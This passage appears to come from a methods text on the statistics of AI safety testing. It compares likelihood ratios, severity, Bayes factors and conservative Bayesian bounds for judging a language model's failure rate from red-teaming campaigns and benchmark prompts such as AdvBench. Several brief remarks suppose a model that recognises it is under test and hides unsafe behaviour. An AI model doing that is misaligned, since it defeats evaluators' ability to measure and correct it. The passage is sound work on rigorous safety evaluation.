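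Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing is then nine times more probable with an acceptable model, which gives 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. Three such campaigns favour safety by 729 to 1. If unsafe models fail on a fixed set of prompts at a rate of 0.001 and acceptable ones at 0.0005, it would take about 4,400 clean tests to match the evidence from one empty campaign.

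If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five empty campaigns together give only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one empty campaign in the previous case. If it succeeded equally often against acceptable and unacceptable models, an empty campaign would provide no evidence. The attack success rate, which red teams commonly report, is 90% in all three cases. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real procedure.

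To estimate q₁, a tester needs to run the campaign on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Without one, nobody can tell whether a campaign found nothing because the model is safe or because the attack was ineffective. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

A few runs against the control are not enough to estimate q₁ precisely. If a campaign succeeds in nine runs out of ten, the 95% lower confidence bound on q₁ is only about 0.61. With q₀ at 0.1, an empty campaign could then favour safety by a factor of as little as 2.3, rather than 9. The control can also overstate q₁ for the target model if the target recognises that it is under test and hides the behaviour.

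Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. A tester who knows only an upper limit on q₀ can use that limit in the formula to get a cautious figure.

The five empty campaigns also show a weakness in relying on the ratio alone. If the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five empty runs in a row would happen only about once in 13,000 attempts with an acceptable model. With an unsafe one, they would happen once in 100,000. A sensible auditor would suspect a broken procedure or a model that had noticed the test. The ratio of 7.6 doesn't reflect this problem, because it only compares how well the two explanations fit the result and doesn't measure whether either fits well.

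### Severity

In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) says a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test had a high probability of producing a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this idea to software that makes predictions about people. It treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intend as a hypothesis that must survive attempts to refute it, and designs a test that would probably detect when the claim is false.

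For a clean result the calculation is short. Take the claim that the failure rate is below some value c. A worse result would have been one or more failures. If the claim were false, the true rate would be c or higher, and the probability of at least one failure in n tests would be at least

1 − (1 − c)^n.

This is the severity with which the claim passes. The auditor's 520 clean tests give the following values.

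| Claim | Severity after 520 clean tests |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 0.0005 | 0.23 |
| Below 0.001 | 0.41 |
| Below 0.002 | 0.65 |
| Below 0.0057 | 0.95 |
| Below 0.01 | 0.99 |

The developer's claim of a rate below 0.001 passes with a severity of only 0.41, because a system exactly at that threshold would have shown at least one failure in the 520 tests just 41% of the time. If the tests had produced one failure, the severity would have been about 0.10. Severity depends on the claim being tested, so the same 520 tests can be a poor test of a rate below 0.001 and still a severe test of a rate below 0.01.

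Mayo recommends this way of reading negative results, especially in risk assessment. In one example, a test on 100 measurements shows no significant increase above zero. The result supports "the increase is below 0.2" with a severity of 0.84, but supports "the increase is below 0.05" with a severity of only 0.31. The data therefore don't justify claiming that any increase must be under 0.05, and a critic can show this by assigning probabilities only to the test results.

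Severity is not the probability that the claim is true. In this example it adds no new number, since "below 0.0057" has severity 0.95 because 0.0057 is the 95% upper confidence bound. Mayo objects that confidence intervals treat all the values inside them alike, whereas severity gives each possible claim its own figure. The developer learns from the interval that a failure rate of 0.001 is not ruled out, and from the severity how poorly the tests probed the claim that the rate is below 0.001.

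Two clean results with the same likelihood ratio can differ in severity. Suppose a campaign has a 0.9 probability of eliciting a failure from an unsafe model and a 0.1 probability of eliciting one from an acceptable model. If the campaign finds no failures, the likelihood ratio is the same as for about 4,400 clean prompts with failure rates of 0.001 for the unsafe model and 0.0005 for the acceptable one. But an unsafe model passes the campaign 10% of the time and passes all the prompts only 1.2% of the time, so the severity is 0.90 for the campaign and 0.99 for the prompts. The prompts also produce more false alarms, because an acceptable model passes all of them only 11% of the time, compared with 90% for the campaign. A regulator who mainly fears releasing an unsafe model still has reason to prefer the prompts, despite the equal likelihood ratios.

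### Rivals made to fit the data

Mayo's main objection to the law of likelihood is that a tester can write the rival hypothesis after seeing the data. If the system had failed once in the 520 tests, on prompt 317, the tester could propose that it always fails on that prompt and never on the others. This hypothesis makes the observed result certain. Under a constant failure rate of 0.001, the probability of a failure on that prompt alone is about 0.0006, so the data favour the tailored hypothesis by about 1,700 to 1. If the failure had come on prompt 42, a hypothesis about prompt 42 would have done equally well. A developer who patches the one prompt and declares the problem solved is relying on this kind of explanation.

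Royall accepted the consequence and illustrated it with a pack of cards. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack and turns up the ace of diamonds. Under the law, this favours by 52 to 1 the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis that the pack is normal. Any other card would favour its own trick pack just as strongly, so a normal pack always yields evidence that it is not normal. Royall argued that people find this disturbing because they confuse evidence with belief. The card is evidence for the trick pack, but such packs are so rare that nobody should believe in one after seeing a single card.

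*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* gives three reasons not to rely on a low prior to correct for searching the data for a hypothesis. First, a hypothesis can be equally believable whether the tester named it in advance or found it by searching, so a low prior cannot separate the two cases. Second, explanations invented after the fact are often very convincing, so the inventor's own beliefs are a poor safeguard. Third, the search makes the test worse at finding errors, whatever anyone believes about the hypothesis.

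Searching across many topics for a clean result lowers the severity of the resulting claim but leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. Suppose a developer runs 299 prompts on each of twenty topics, finds no failures on one of them, and announces that the failure rate on that topic is below 1%. If the topic had been chosen beforehand, the claim would pass with a severity of 0.95. But if all twenty topics had a failure rate of exactly 1%, at least one would show no failures about 64% of the time, so the severity of a claim found by searching is only 0.36. The likelihood ratio for the topic is the same in both cases. Royall would leave readers to discount the announcement through their prior beliefs, whereas Mayo counts the discount as part of the evidence.

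Some defenders of likelihood try to exclude tailored rivals. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, argues that the law of likelihood compares only different values of a parameter within one statistical model. In the binomial model that parameter is the common failure rate, and "fails on prompt 317 alone" is not one of its values. Lew's restriction works if the tester sticks to that model. It is less effective for a language model, whose failure probability varies from prompt to prompt, because a statistical model that allows for this variation can also include the tailored hypothesis. In the comments on Mayo's 2014 essay, a reader raised much the same objection with Lew, asking what prevents someone from enlarging the model to include both rivals. Lew answered that the enlarged model must still assign a definite probability to the data for every value of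 its parameters.

Hacking gave up the law in 1972, partly because equal likelihood ratios in different kinds of experiment did not seem to represent equal support. Other early supporters, including the statistician Allan Birnbaum, abandoned it because it does not control how often the evidence misleads. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) finds no agreement among statisticians on the wider question of whether to prefer methods based on error probabilities or Bayesian methods, which, like the law, use likelihoods.

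In an audit, much of the disagreement disappears if the tester names both rates and all the topics before running any tests. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1959 that when both hypotheses are simple and fixed in advance, the probability that the data will favour the false one by a factor of r or more is at most 1/r. If the true failure rate is 0.001, a test planned this way has at most a 10% chance of favouring 0.0005 by ten to one or more. With 4,602 tests, the actual chance is about 1%, because only a clean result would favour 0.0005 that strongly.

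## Hypotheses that cover a range of rates and have a direction

Savage's guarantee requires two exact rates, and a developer who claims a failure rate below 0.001 has not specified either one. The claim is a composite hypothesis, one that covers a range of rates. The auditor's 520 tests come out clean 62.6% of the time if the true rate is 0.0009, and 99.95% of the time if it is one in a million. Both rates satisfy the claim, so a clean result has no single probability under it. The same is true of the opposite claim, "0.001 or higher", under which the probability of a clean result ranges from 59.4% at the threshold down to zero for a system that always fails.

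A statistician has to turn each range into one number to weigh the claim as a whole. Classical tests use the least favourable rate in the null hypothesis, the general law of likelihood uses the best-fitting rate in each range, and a Bayes factor averages over all the rates in each range.

### The least favourable rate

In a classical test of the developer's claim, the null hypothesis is that the rate is 0.001 or higher, and the test rejects it only if the result would be very surprising under that hypothesis. A result can be surprising under some of those rates and not under others. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) handles this by defining the p-value as the highest probability that any rate in the null hypothesis gives to a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Of the rates in the null hypothesis, 0.001 makes a clean result most likely, so the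 p-value is 0.999^520, or 0.594.

This is why the earlier calculations could use the threshold alone. A rule that wrongly passes a system at the threshold 5% of the time will pass any worse system less often. The 5% limit therefore covers every unsafe rate, and the auditor does not have to decide which unsafe rates are likely. The drawback is that the verdict always depends on the unsafe system that is hardest to tell from a safe one, even if nobody thinks the audited system is that close to the threshold.

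### The best-fitting rate

The statisticians David Bickel and Zhiwei Zhang independently extended the law of likelihood to ranges. Zhang (2009) derives the extension from two axioms in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*. First, if every rate in range A makes the data more probable than any rate in range B does, the data support A over B. Second, if the data support a narrow hypothesis over B, they also support any wider hypothesis that follows from it over B.

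Suppose the best-fitting rate in A makes the data more probable than any rate in B. The first axiom then implies that the data support that single rate over B. If that rate is the true one, A is also true, so the second axiom implies that the data support A over B. We therefore only need to compare the best-fitting rate in each range. Zhang measures the strength of the evidence by the ratio of these two rates' likelihoods, but concedes that the axioms don't require this measure.

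For the auditor's clean result, the best-fitting rate below the threshold is zero, which gives the result a probability of 1. The best-fitting rate at or above the threshold is 0.001, which gives it a probability of 0.594. The ratio is 1/0.594, or 1.68, which is also the most that 520 clean tests can favour any single lower rate over 0.001. For a clean result, this ratio is always the reciprocal of the p-value, so the first two methods agree. The 2,995 clean tests that lower the p-value to 5% also raise the ratio to 20. Reaching Royall's benchmarks of 8 and 32 requires 2,079 and 3,465 clean tests, respectively.

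In Royall's medical example, 9 of 17 patients had a success. When rates were compared in pairs, the evidence about a success rate of 0.2 depended on which other rate it was compared with. Zhang uses the method to compare "above 0.2" directly with "at most 0.2" and gets a ratio of 91 in favour of the higher range.

### The average over each range

A Bayes factor averages the probability of the data over all the rates in each range, with prior weights that express how plausible each rate was before the test. Like a likelihood ratio, it multiplies the prior odds. The simplest weights are uniform, so that every rate between 0 and 1 counts equally. The average probability of a clean result is then

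(1 − 0.999^521) / (521 × 0.001) = 0.780

for rates below 0.001, and

0.999^521 / (521 × 0.999) = 0.00114

for higher rates. The Bayes factor is the first divided by the second, about 683 in favour of the developer's claim.

Another common choice is a prior that is uniform in the logarithm of the rate, which gives equal weight to each tenfold step. If this prior runs from one in a million to 1, the two averages are 0.934 and 0.0775, and the Bayes factor is about 12. The table adds a third prior, uniform from 0 to 0.002, and shows how each figure changes if one of the 520 tests fails.

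| Method | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| p-value for the null "0.001 or higher" | 0.594 | 0.904 |
| Ratio of best fits | 1.68 for the claim | 1.19 against it |
| Bayes factor, uniform from 0 to 1 | 683 for the claim | 107 for the claim |
| Bayes factor, uniform in the logarithm from one in a million to 1 | 12 for the claim | 1.5 against it |
| Bayes factor, uniform from 0 to 0.002 | 1.68 for the claim | 1.9 against it |

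The factor of 683 comes almost entirely from rates that nobody was worried about. Under the uniform prior, 99% of the weight on the unsafe side lies on rates above 1%, where a clean result has at most a 0.54% chance. The tests easily refute those rates, and all of that evidence counts as support for a rate below 0.001. The logarithmic prior puts a third of its unsafe weight between 0.001 and 0.01, where a clean result is much more likely. If that prior stopped at 0.01 instead of 1, the Bayes factor would fall from 12 to 4.

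A large Bayes factor also doesn't necessarily mean high confidence. Someone who held the uniform prior from 0 to 1 would start with only 0.1% confidence in the claim, since the safe range is a thousandth of the whole, and would have 40.6% after the clean result. Combining the same factor with even prior odds would give 99.9%. The logarithmic prior starts at even odds, because it covers three tenfold steps on each side of the threshold, and it ends at 92%. As Chugg and colleagues point out, a prior that is uniform on one scale is generally not uniform on another, so "uniform" is not a neutral choice.

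The column for one failure is more worrying, because one failure is strong evidence of safety under the uniform prior but weak evidence of danger under the other methods. Royall had noticed that the prior can determine whether data raise or lower the odds on a range, unless every rate in one range fits the data better than every rate in the other. A clean result is an exception, because any rate below 0.001 makes it more probable than any higher rate does. It therefore favours the claim under every method, and only the strength of the evidence varies. With one failure, the best-fitting rate is 1 in 520, and rates far below it fit badly, as do rates far above it, so even the direction of the evidence depends on how the rates are weighted.

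Chugg and colleagues also note that Bayes factors for composite hypotheses don't generally limit how often the evidence is misleading. For example, a system exactly at the threshold has at most one failure in 520 tests 90% of the time, and with a uniform prior, each such result gives a Bayes factor of at least 107 in favour of a false claim. A system with twice the permitted failure rate produces a Bayes factor this high 72% of the time. If the hypotheses had been two exact rates fixed in advance, Savage's bound would have limited the probability of such misleading evidence to about 1%. E-values provide such a limit for hypotheses that cover a range of rates.

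### Objections to the best-fit ratio

Royall held that the law of likelihood does not apply to composite hypotheses, and considered this a strength of the law. According to *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (Chalom and Prado, 2015), A. W. F. Edwards, another founder of the likelihood school, dismissed such hypotheses as "uninteresting to science". The statistician Jeffrey Blume argued that a graph of the likelihood for every rate is enough, and that there is no unique rule for reducing the likelihoods in a range to one number. That number could be the highest likelihood, the average, or even the lowest.

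Zhang replies that a graph doesn't show whether the evidence supports one stated hypothesis over another, which a clinical trial has to determine. An audit with a threshold has to determine this too. Zhang also rejects using the lowest likelihood, because it can give infinitely strong evidence for a single rate over the trivially true hypothesis that the rate is anything at all. Averaging is the Bayesian approach, and it brings in information from outside the data. These are good reasons to prefer the best fit among the three, but they don't show that it is the only reasonable measure.

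*From Likelihood to Plausibility* (Monney, 2013) gives an example in which the probabilities of the data don't determine the strength of the evidence. Someone draws a white ball from an urn of four balls. Monney describes the draw using two mechanisms, and each outcome has the same probability under both. Under one mechanism, the white ball favours "two or three of the four are white" over "one or two are white" by a factor of 1.4. Under the other, the factor is 1.5, which is the ratio of the two hypotheses' maximum likelihoods. Monney's general measure reduces to a sum of likelihoods in one special case and to their maximum in another.

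A more practical problem is that best-fit ratios from separate studies cannot generally be multiplied. Chalom and Prado consider this the greatest difficulty with the general law. Suppose one audit finds no failures in 520 tests and a second audit of the same system finds one failure in another 520. The first result favours the claim by a ratio of 1.68 and the second goes against it by 1.19, so together they seem to favour it by 1.41. But one failure in 1,040 tests gives a ratio of 1.001, practically no evidence. The product is wrong because the two ratios are calculated from different best-fitting rates, while the system has only one failure rate. Multiplying does work for two clean audits, giving 2.83, because a rate of zero fits best in both. Bayes factors can be multiplied if the prior is fixed beforehand and its weights are updated after each audit.

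The best-fit ratio has no built-in error rate either, so the tester has to work one out from the design of the test. For a threshold on one failure rate, Zhang's large-sample theory implies that a system exactly at the threshold will get a ratio of 8 or more in favour of the claim only about 2% of the time.

### Plausibility that is calibrated for every range

Possibility-theoretic inference still compares each rate with the best-fitting rate, but adds an error guarantee. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, start with the relative likelihood of each rate, which is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting rate. They define the plausibility of a rate as the probability that a system with that rate would produce a result that fits it at least as badly as the observed result does.

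A rate of 0.001 has a relative likelihood of 0.594 given the clean result. The relative likelihood would have been 0.84 if the auditor had found one failure, 0.30 with two, and lower still with more. So every outcome except a single failure fits this rate at least as badly as the clean result does. A system with this rate has exactly one failure 30.9% of the time, so the plausibility of the rate is 1 − 0.309, or 0.69.

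The plausibility of a range is the highest plausibility of any rate in it. The range "0.001 or higher" therefore has a plausibility of 0.69, and "below 0.001" has a plausibility of 1 because it contains the best-fitting rate. Cella and Martin also define the support for a range as 1 minus the plausibility of everything outside it. The developer's claim that the rate is below 0.001 has a support of only 0.31, while "below 0.01" has a support of 0.994 from the same tests.

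The support for a claim and the support for its opposite don't have to add up to 1, as their probabilities would. Here the claim has support 0.31 and its opposite has 0, and the remaining 0.69 represents what the tests leave undecided. Cella and Martin treat only low plausibility and high support as informative. A plausibility of 1 means only that the data don't count against the claim.

The guarantee covers every range at once. Whatever the true rate, there is at most a 5% chance that any range containing it gets a plausibility of 5% or less. This is because a range containing the true rate is at least as plausible as the true rate itself, so its plausibility can be that low only if the true rate's is too. There is likewise at most a 5% chance that any false range gets a support of 95% or more. An auditor can therefore search for the lowest threshold with support of at least 95% after seeing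 the results, and the 5% limit still holds. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) treats covering all hypotheses together as critical to the method's reliability.

Ordinary probabilities can't provide this. Cella and Martin cite the false confidence theorem, which shows that any method that turns data into a probability distribution over rates will tend to give high probability to some false hypotheses. These hypotheses can be contrived, such as "the rate is anywhere outside a tiny interval around 0.002" when the rate is 0.002. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to unrestricted searching over hypotheses than to using a single threshold fixed in advance.

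For a binomial failure rate, the practical gain is modest. According to *Inferential Models* (2026), the resulting plausibility regions are closely related to exact binomial tests and Clopper-Pearson intervals. The 520 clean tests give "below 0.006" a support of 0.95, while the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.00574. The two differ slightly because this construction also counts surprisingly high numbers of failures as bad fits. A construction based on the one-sided test alone would give the unsafe range a plausibility of 0.594 and the developer's claim a support of 0.41, the same as its severity. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) proves that any confidence sets with guaranteed coverage can serve as the starting point.

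### Which hypothesis the tester has to reject

The developer's claim is also directional, since it places the rate on one side of a value. Swapping the "safe" and "unsafe" hypotheses inverts a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor but does not change the conclusion. In a classical test, the swap can reverse the verdict, because the tester keeps the null hypothesis unless there is strong evidence against it.

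So far the null has been "unsafe", and no system can pass with only 520 tests. A developer could instead make "safe" the null and withdraw the system only if the number of failures would be surprising at a rate of 0.001. At that rate, two or more failures occur 9.6% of the time and three or more occur 1.6% of the time, so with the usual 5% limit the developer withdraws the system only if it fails three or more times. A system with twice the permitted rate passes this test 91% of the time, and one with five times the permitted rate passes 52% of the time.

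The second test also rewards the developer for testing less. With only ten tests, one failure is enough to reject "safe", but a system that fails on 5% of inputs, fifty times the threshold, still passes 60% of the time. When "unsafe" is the null, no system can pass unless the developer runs enough tests.

This is why failing to reject "safe" is not evidence of safety. Zhang quantifies this by applying the best-fit ratio to the verdict alone, which is all a reader has when a report gives no raw data. In a typical one-sided test with a 5% error limit, rejecting the null favours the alternative by a factor of 20, but not rejecting it favours the null by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. In the 520-test version with "safe" as the null, a pass favours "safe" by a factor of 1.02. The full data are a little more informative, since a clean result favours "safe" by a factor of 1.68, but the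 statement "we found no significant evidence that the rate exceeds 0.001" carries almost no information.

The choice of null determines which error the 5% limit applies to. If the null is "unsafe", the limit applies to certifying an unsafe system, and the developer has the burden of proof. If the null is "safe", the limit applies to rejecting a safe system, and the burden falls on whoever wants to stop the release. A regulator who fears an unsafe release more than a needless delay should therefore make "unsafe" the null.

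### Room for an inconclusive verdict

An auditor can run both hypothesis tests and report a verdict only when one of them rejects its null. With 10,000 trials and a 5% limit on each error rate, the auditor concludes that the failure rate is below 0.001 if there are four or fewer failures, and above 0.001 if there are sixteen or more. Five to fifteen failures are inconclusive. The table shows how often systems with different true rates get each verdict.

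| True failure rate | "Below 0.001" | Inconclusive | "Above 0.001" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.0005 | 44% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| 0.002 | under 0.1% | 16% | 84% |

A system near the threshold will usually get no verdict, which is reasonable because it would take many more tests to tell which side of the threshold it is on. With 520 tests, three or more failures show that the rate is too high, but even zero failures gives no verdict, so no result can show that the rate is low enough.

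The two cut-offs need not be equally strict. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (Zhang, 2023) studies trials in which doctors raise, lower or keep the dose of a cancer drug according to how many patients have had serious side effects. Under Zhang's rule, doctors raise the dose if the best-fit ratio favours "the side-effect rate is tolerable" by at least a set factor, lower it if the ratio favours the opposite by at least a second set factor, and otherwise keep it. These trials treat only a few patients at each dose, so the evidence is weak. For example, six patients without a serious side effect favour a rate of "30% or less" over "more than 30%" by a factor of 8.5.

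Measured this way, all the established designs that Zhang examined act on ratios below 2, and two of them require much more evidence to lower the dose than to raise it. Zhang can think of no general reason for this and recommends requiring more evidence to raise the dose, since raising it by mistake is the more dangerous error. An auditor could likewise require a ratio of 20 to certify a system but only 8 to reject it. Three failures in 520 tests favour "0.001 or higher" by a ratio of 16, which is enough to reject the system under that rule.

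The tester can also leave a gap between acceptable and unacceptable failure rates. They might call 0.0005 or lower acceptable and 0.001 or higher unacceptable, and make no guarantee about systems in between. The earlier plan of about 19,440 tests has this gap, and gives a system at 0.0005 an 80% chance of passing. A system at 0.0007 passes about 40% of the time, and neither passing nor failing it would count as an error. A narrower gap leaves fewer systems between the two rates but requires more tests.

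### No worse than another system

A non-inferiority claim compares a new system's failure rate with an old system's instead of with a fixed threshold. The developer claims that the new rate exceeds the old one by less than a stated margin. The null hypothesis is that the new rate is higher by at least that margin, so the burden of proof again falls on the developer.

Zhang (2009) reanalyses a trial in which 164 children with a kidney cancer received either chemotherapy or radiation. Doctors wanted to know whether chemotherapy was non-inferior, meaning that its response rate was at most 10 percentage points lower than that of radiation. The tumour responded in 83 of 88 children on chemotherapy and 69 of 76 on radiation. The best-fit ratio is 138 in favour of non-inferiority but only 1.4 in favour of the claim that chemotherapy is better. The same data are strong evidence for the first claim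 and negligible evidence for the second, entirely because the first allows a 10-point margin.

Comparing two systems takes more tests than comparing one system with a threshold, because both rates are uncertain. Kaur's figure of about 3,679 prompts per system, for detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, matches the standard approximation:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

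Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% error limit, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, needs 4,670 prompts per system. If a single system has a 0.5% failure rate, about 1,940 prompts, with up to twelve failures allowed, give roughly an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 1%. That is about a quarter of the 7,358 prompts the one-sided comparison needs in total.

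Kaur's figure is for showing that a system has improved. If both systems fail 1% of the time and the developer only wants to show that the new one is less than 0.5 percentage points worse, the same formula gives about 4,900 prompts per system. At a failure rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, it gives about 49,400.

Finding no significant difference between two versions does not establish non-inferiority. Suppose the failure rate doubles from 0.5% in the old version to 1% in the new one, and the developer runs AdvBench's 520 prompts on each. By Kaur's estimate of the benchmark's power, the developer would report no significant difference about 77% of the time.

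If developers compare each release only with the one before, the failure rate can rise gradually even when every non-inferiority claim is properly established. Five releases, each 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, would all be within a margin of 0.3 points, but together they would raise the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Comparing every release with the same original version, or with a fixed threshold, would reveal the increase.

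## Prior knowledge and conservative Bayesian bounds

An auditor usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how the developer built it and how earlier versions behaved. Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on what the auditor believed beforehand.

### Updating a beta prior

The usual prior for a single failure rate is a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). Its density at a rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The probability of k failures in n tests is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, and the product has the same form as the prior, so the posterior is

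Beta(α + k, β + n − k).

The auditor simply adds the failures to α and the successes to β.

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and the 520 clean tests turn it into Beta(1, 521). The probability that the failure rate is below 0.001 is then 1 − 0.999^521, or 0.41. With one failure in the 520 tests, that probability would be 0.10. Reaching 95% takes 2,994 clean tests, one fewer than the classical method requires.

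That agreement depends on the choice of prior. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another common default and puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1. With this prior, the probability is 0.69 after the same 520 clean tests and reaches 95% after only about 1,920. Neither prior is based on any knowledge about the system.

A more informative prior works like a set of tests that the auditor has already run. An auditor who starts with a Beta(1, 2475) prior has the same beliefs as one who started with a uniform prior and then saw 2,474 clean tests. Before running any tests, this auditor is already 92% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001, and 520 clean tests raise that confidence to 95%.

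### How little testing alone can establish

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how serious this problem becomes for very low failure rates. Civil aviation required some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what could be inferred from a period of failure-free running about whether a system met this requirement.

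They assumed a constant failure rate per hour and a flat prior over its possible values. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a clean run gives only an even chance of another clean run of the same length. An observer with no other knowledge who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe that many, which takes about 114,000 years. For separate tests with a uniform prior, after n clean tests the chance that the next m are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 520 clean tests, the auditor has an even chance of another 520 clean tests and a 95% chance of another 27.

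A stronger prior doesn't solve the problem, because the observer has to believe almost the whole claim before the test. In another example, the requirement is a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts only a thousand hours. One prior that meets the requirement after the test already gave a 45.8% chance before it. The other prior in the example started at 49.9%.

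Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could justify such a belief, including the development method's track record. If all n earlier products met their requirements, and the observer started with a uniform prior on the method's success rate, the probability that the next product will meet its requirement is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%. Even this figure depends on the new product resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

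In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective newsletter article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid. They corrected readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 0.0001, and explained that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the software that ran the tests and judged the outputs could be trusted. They also said they would now put much more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim.

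One response is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certifying an aircraft type requires confidence only in an initial period, such as the first six months with a small fleet, rather than in its whole lifetime of flights. Operation during that period then provides evidence for the next. This strategy also depends on prior confidence from the design and checking of the software. With only a uniform prior, a developer who wanted a 95% chance of completing each new period without failure could make it only about 5% as long as all the failure-free operation before it.

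### The worst prior that fits one belief

A beta prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and few assessors could defend all of those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires far fewer prior beliefs. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, an engineering target stricter than the bound b that the developer wants to claim. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the lowest posterior confidence in b that any of them gives.

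We can find the worst prior for a clean result in two steps. First, the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is between 0 and ε, which would satisfy the claim. A clean result supports the claim least when all of that probability is on the rate that makes a clean result least likely. That rate is ε, the highest in the range, so the worst prior puts all of θ there.

Second, the remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies above ε. Any part of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all above b. It also puts it as close to b as possible, because those are the unacceptable rates most likely to produce a clean result. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior confidence that the rate is at most b:

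θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose that ε is 0.0001 and b is the developer's threshold of 0.001. The table shows how the result depends on θ.

| Prior confidence θ | Confidence after 520 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 830 |

The classical method requires 2,995 clean tests regardless of prior beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer if the auditor's prior confidence θ is above about 56%, and more if it is lower. With 520 clean tests, the auditor can reach 95% confidence if θ was at least 92%, much as with the beta prior.

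A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 would pass 830 tests without a failure 44% of the time, whereas the classical plan limits that risk to 5%. The higher risk is acceptable in the Bayesian result because such systems are uncommon under its prior. If 90 of 100 systems had a rate of 0.0001 and the other ten had a rate just above 0.001, about 83 of the 90 and four of the ten would pass, so about 95% of the systems that passed would have the lower rate.

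The stated belief also rules out any bound below ε, however many clean tests the developer runs, because the worst prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, where the claim would be false. Bounds only slightly above ε require many clean tests. With θ at 0.9, claiming a rate below 0.00011 takes about 74,700, compared with 27,200 by the classical method.

The worst prior for one claim may be too optimistic for another, so Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing it. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the system passes 100 tests. The prior that is worst for the claim that the failure rate is below 0.001 gives an expected failure rate of 0.00018. But a prior that puts the remaining 10% of probability at a rate of about 0.01 fits the same belief and gives an expected rate of 0.00049. The second figure is higher because a system with a rate of 0.01 has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests,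 and it fails about ten times as often as one with a rate just above 0.001.

### What could justify the prior confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for θ, using automated vehicles as their example. A vehicle may have a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings it to a stop, which engineers can check by conventional methods. Failure-free simulation can add confidence. For the initial value, they would take the share of similar past systems, checked in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long use, then lower it to allow for doubts about the historical data.

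Each source is harder to use for a language model. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may be a separate component, but if it is a trained model, engineers can't verify it as they would a simple stopping mechanism. A track record takes time to build. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer would need eight successes among eight similar models to justify a θ of 0.9, where success means a failure rate of at most 0.0001. Showing that rate at 95% confidence takes 29,956 tests per model without a failure. Large deployments could supply that many trials, but only if someone finds and counts the failures. The new model would also have to resemble its predecessors in the ways that affect the failure rate.

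Every Bayesian conclusion needs a prior, and even a uniform prior is not neutral. There is still a good case for conservative Bayesian inference, because it reduces the disputed part of the prior to one stated belief. A regulator who thinks the developer's θ is too high can put a lower value into the formula. An auditor can also work backwards from the target conclusion and report the prior confidence it requires, which is 92% for the 520 tests, without claiming to have that confidence.

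The argument against relying on θ is that the method is conservative about everything in the prior except θ. Suppose a developer claims a θ of 0.9 and runs 830 clean tests. The formula gives 95% confidence, but a reader who thinks 0.5 is more reasonable gets only 68%. The developer has an interest in the higher figure. For an AI model with no comparable track record, θ is mostly expert judgement, so a safety argument that needs it to be 0.9 is weak.

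The choice of prior does not protect against poor data either. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a classifier failed but not how, for example whether a safety monitor raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that assessments based on such records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the records conservatively.

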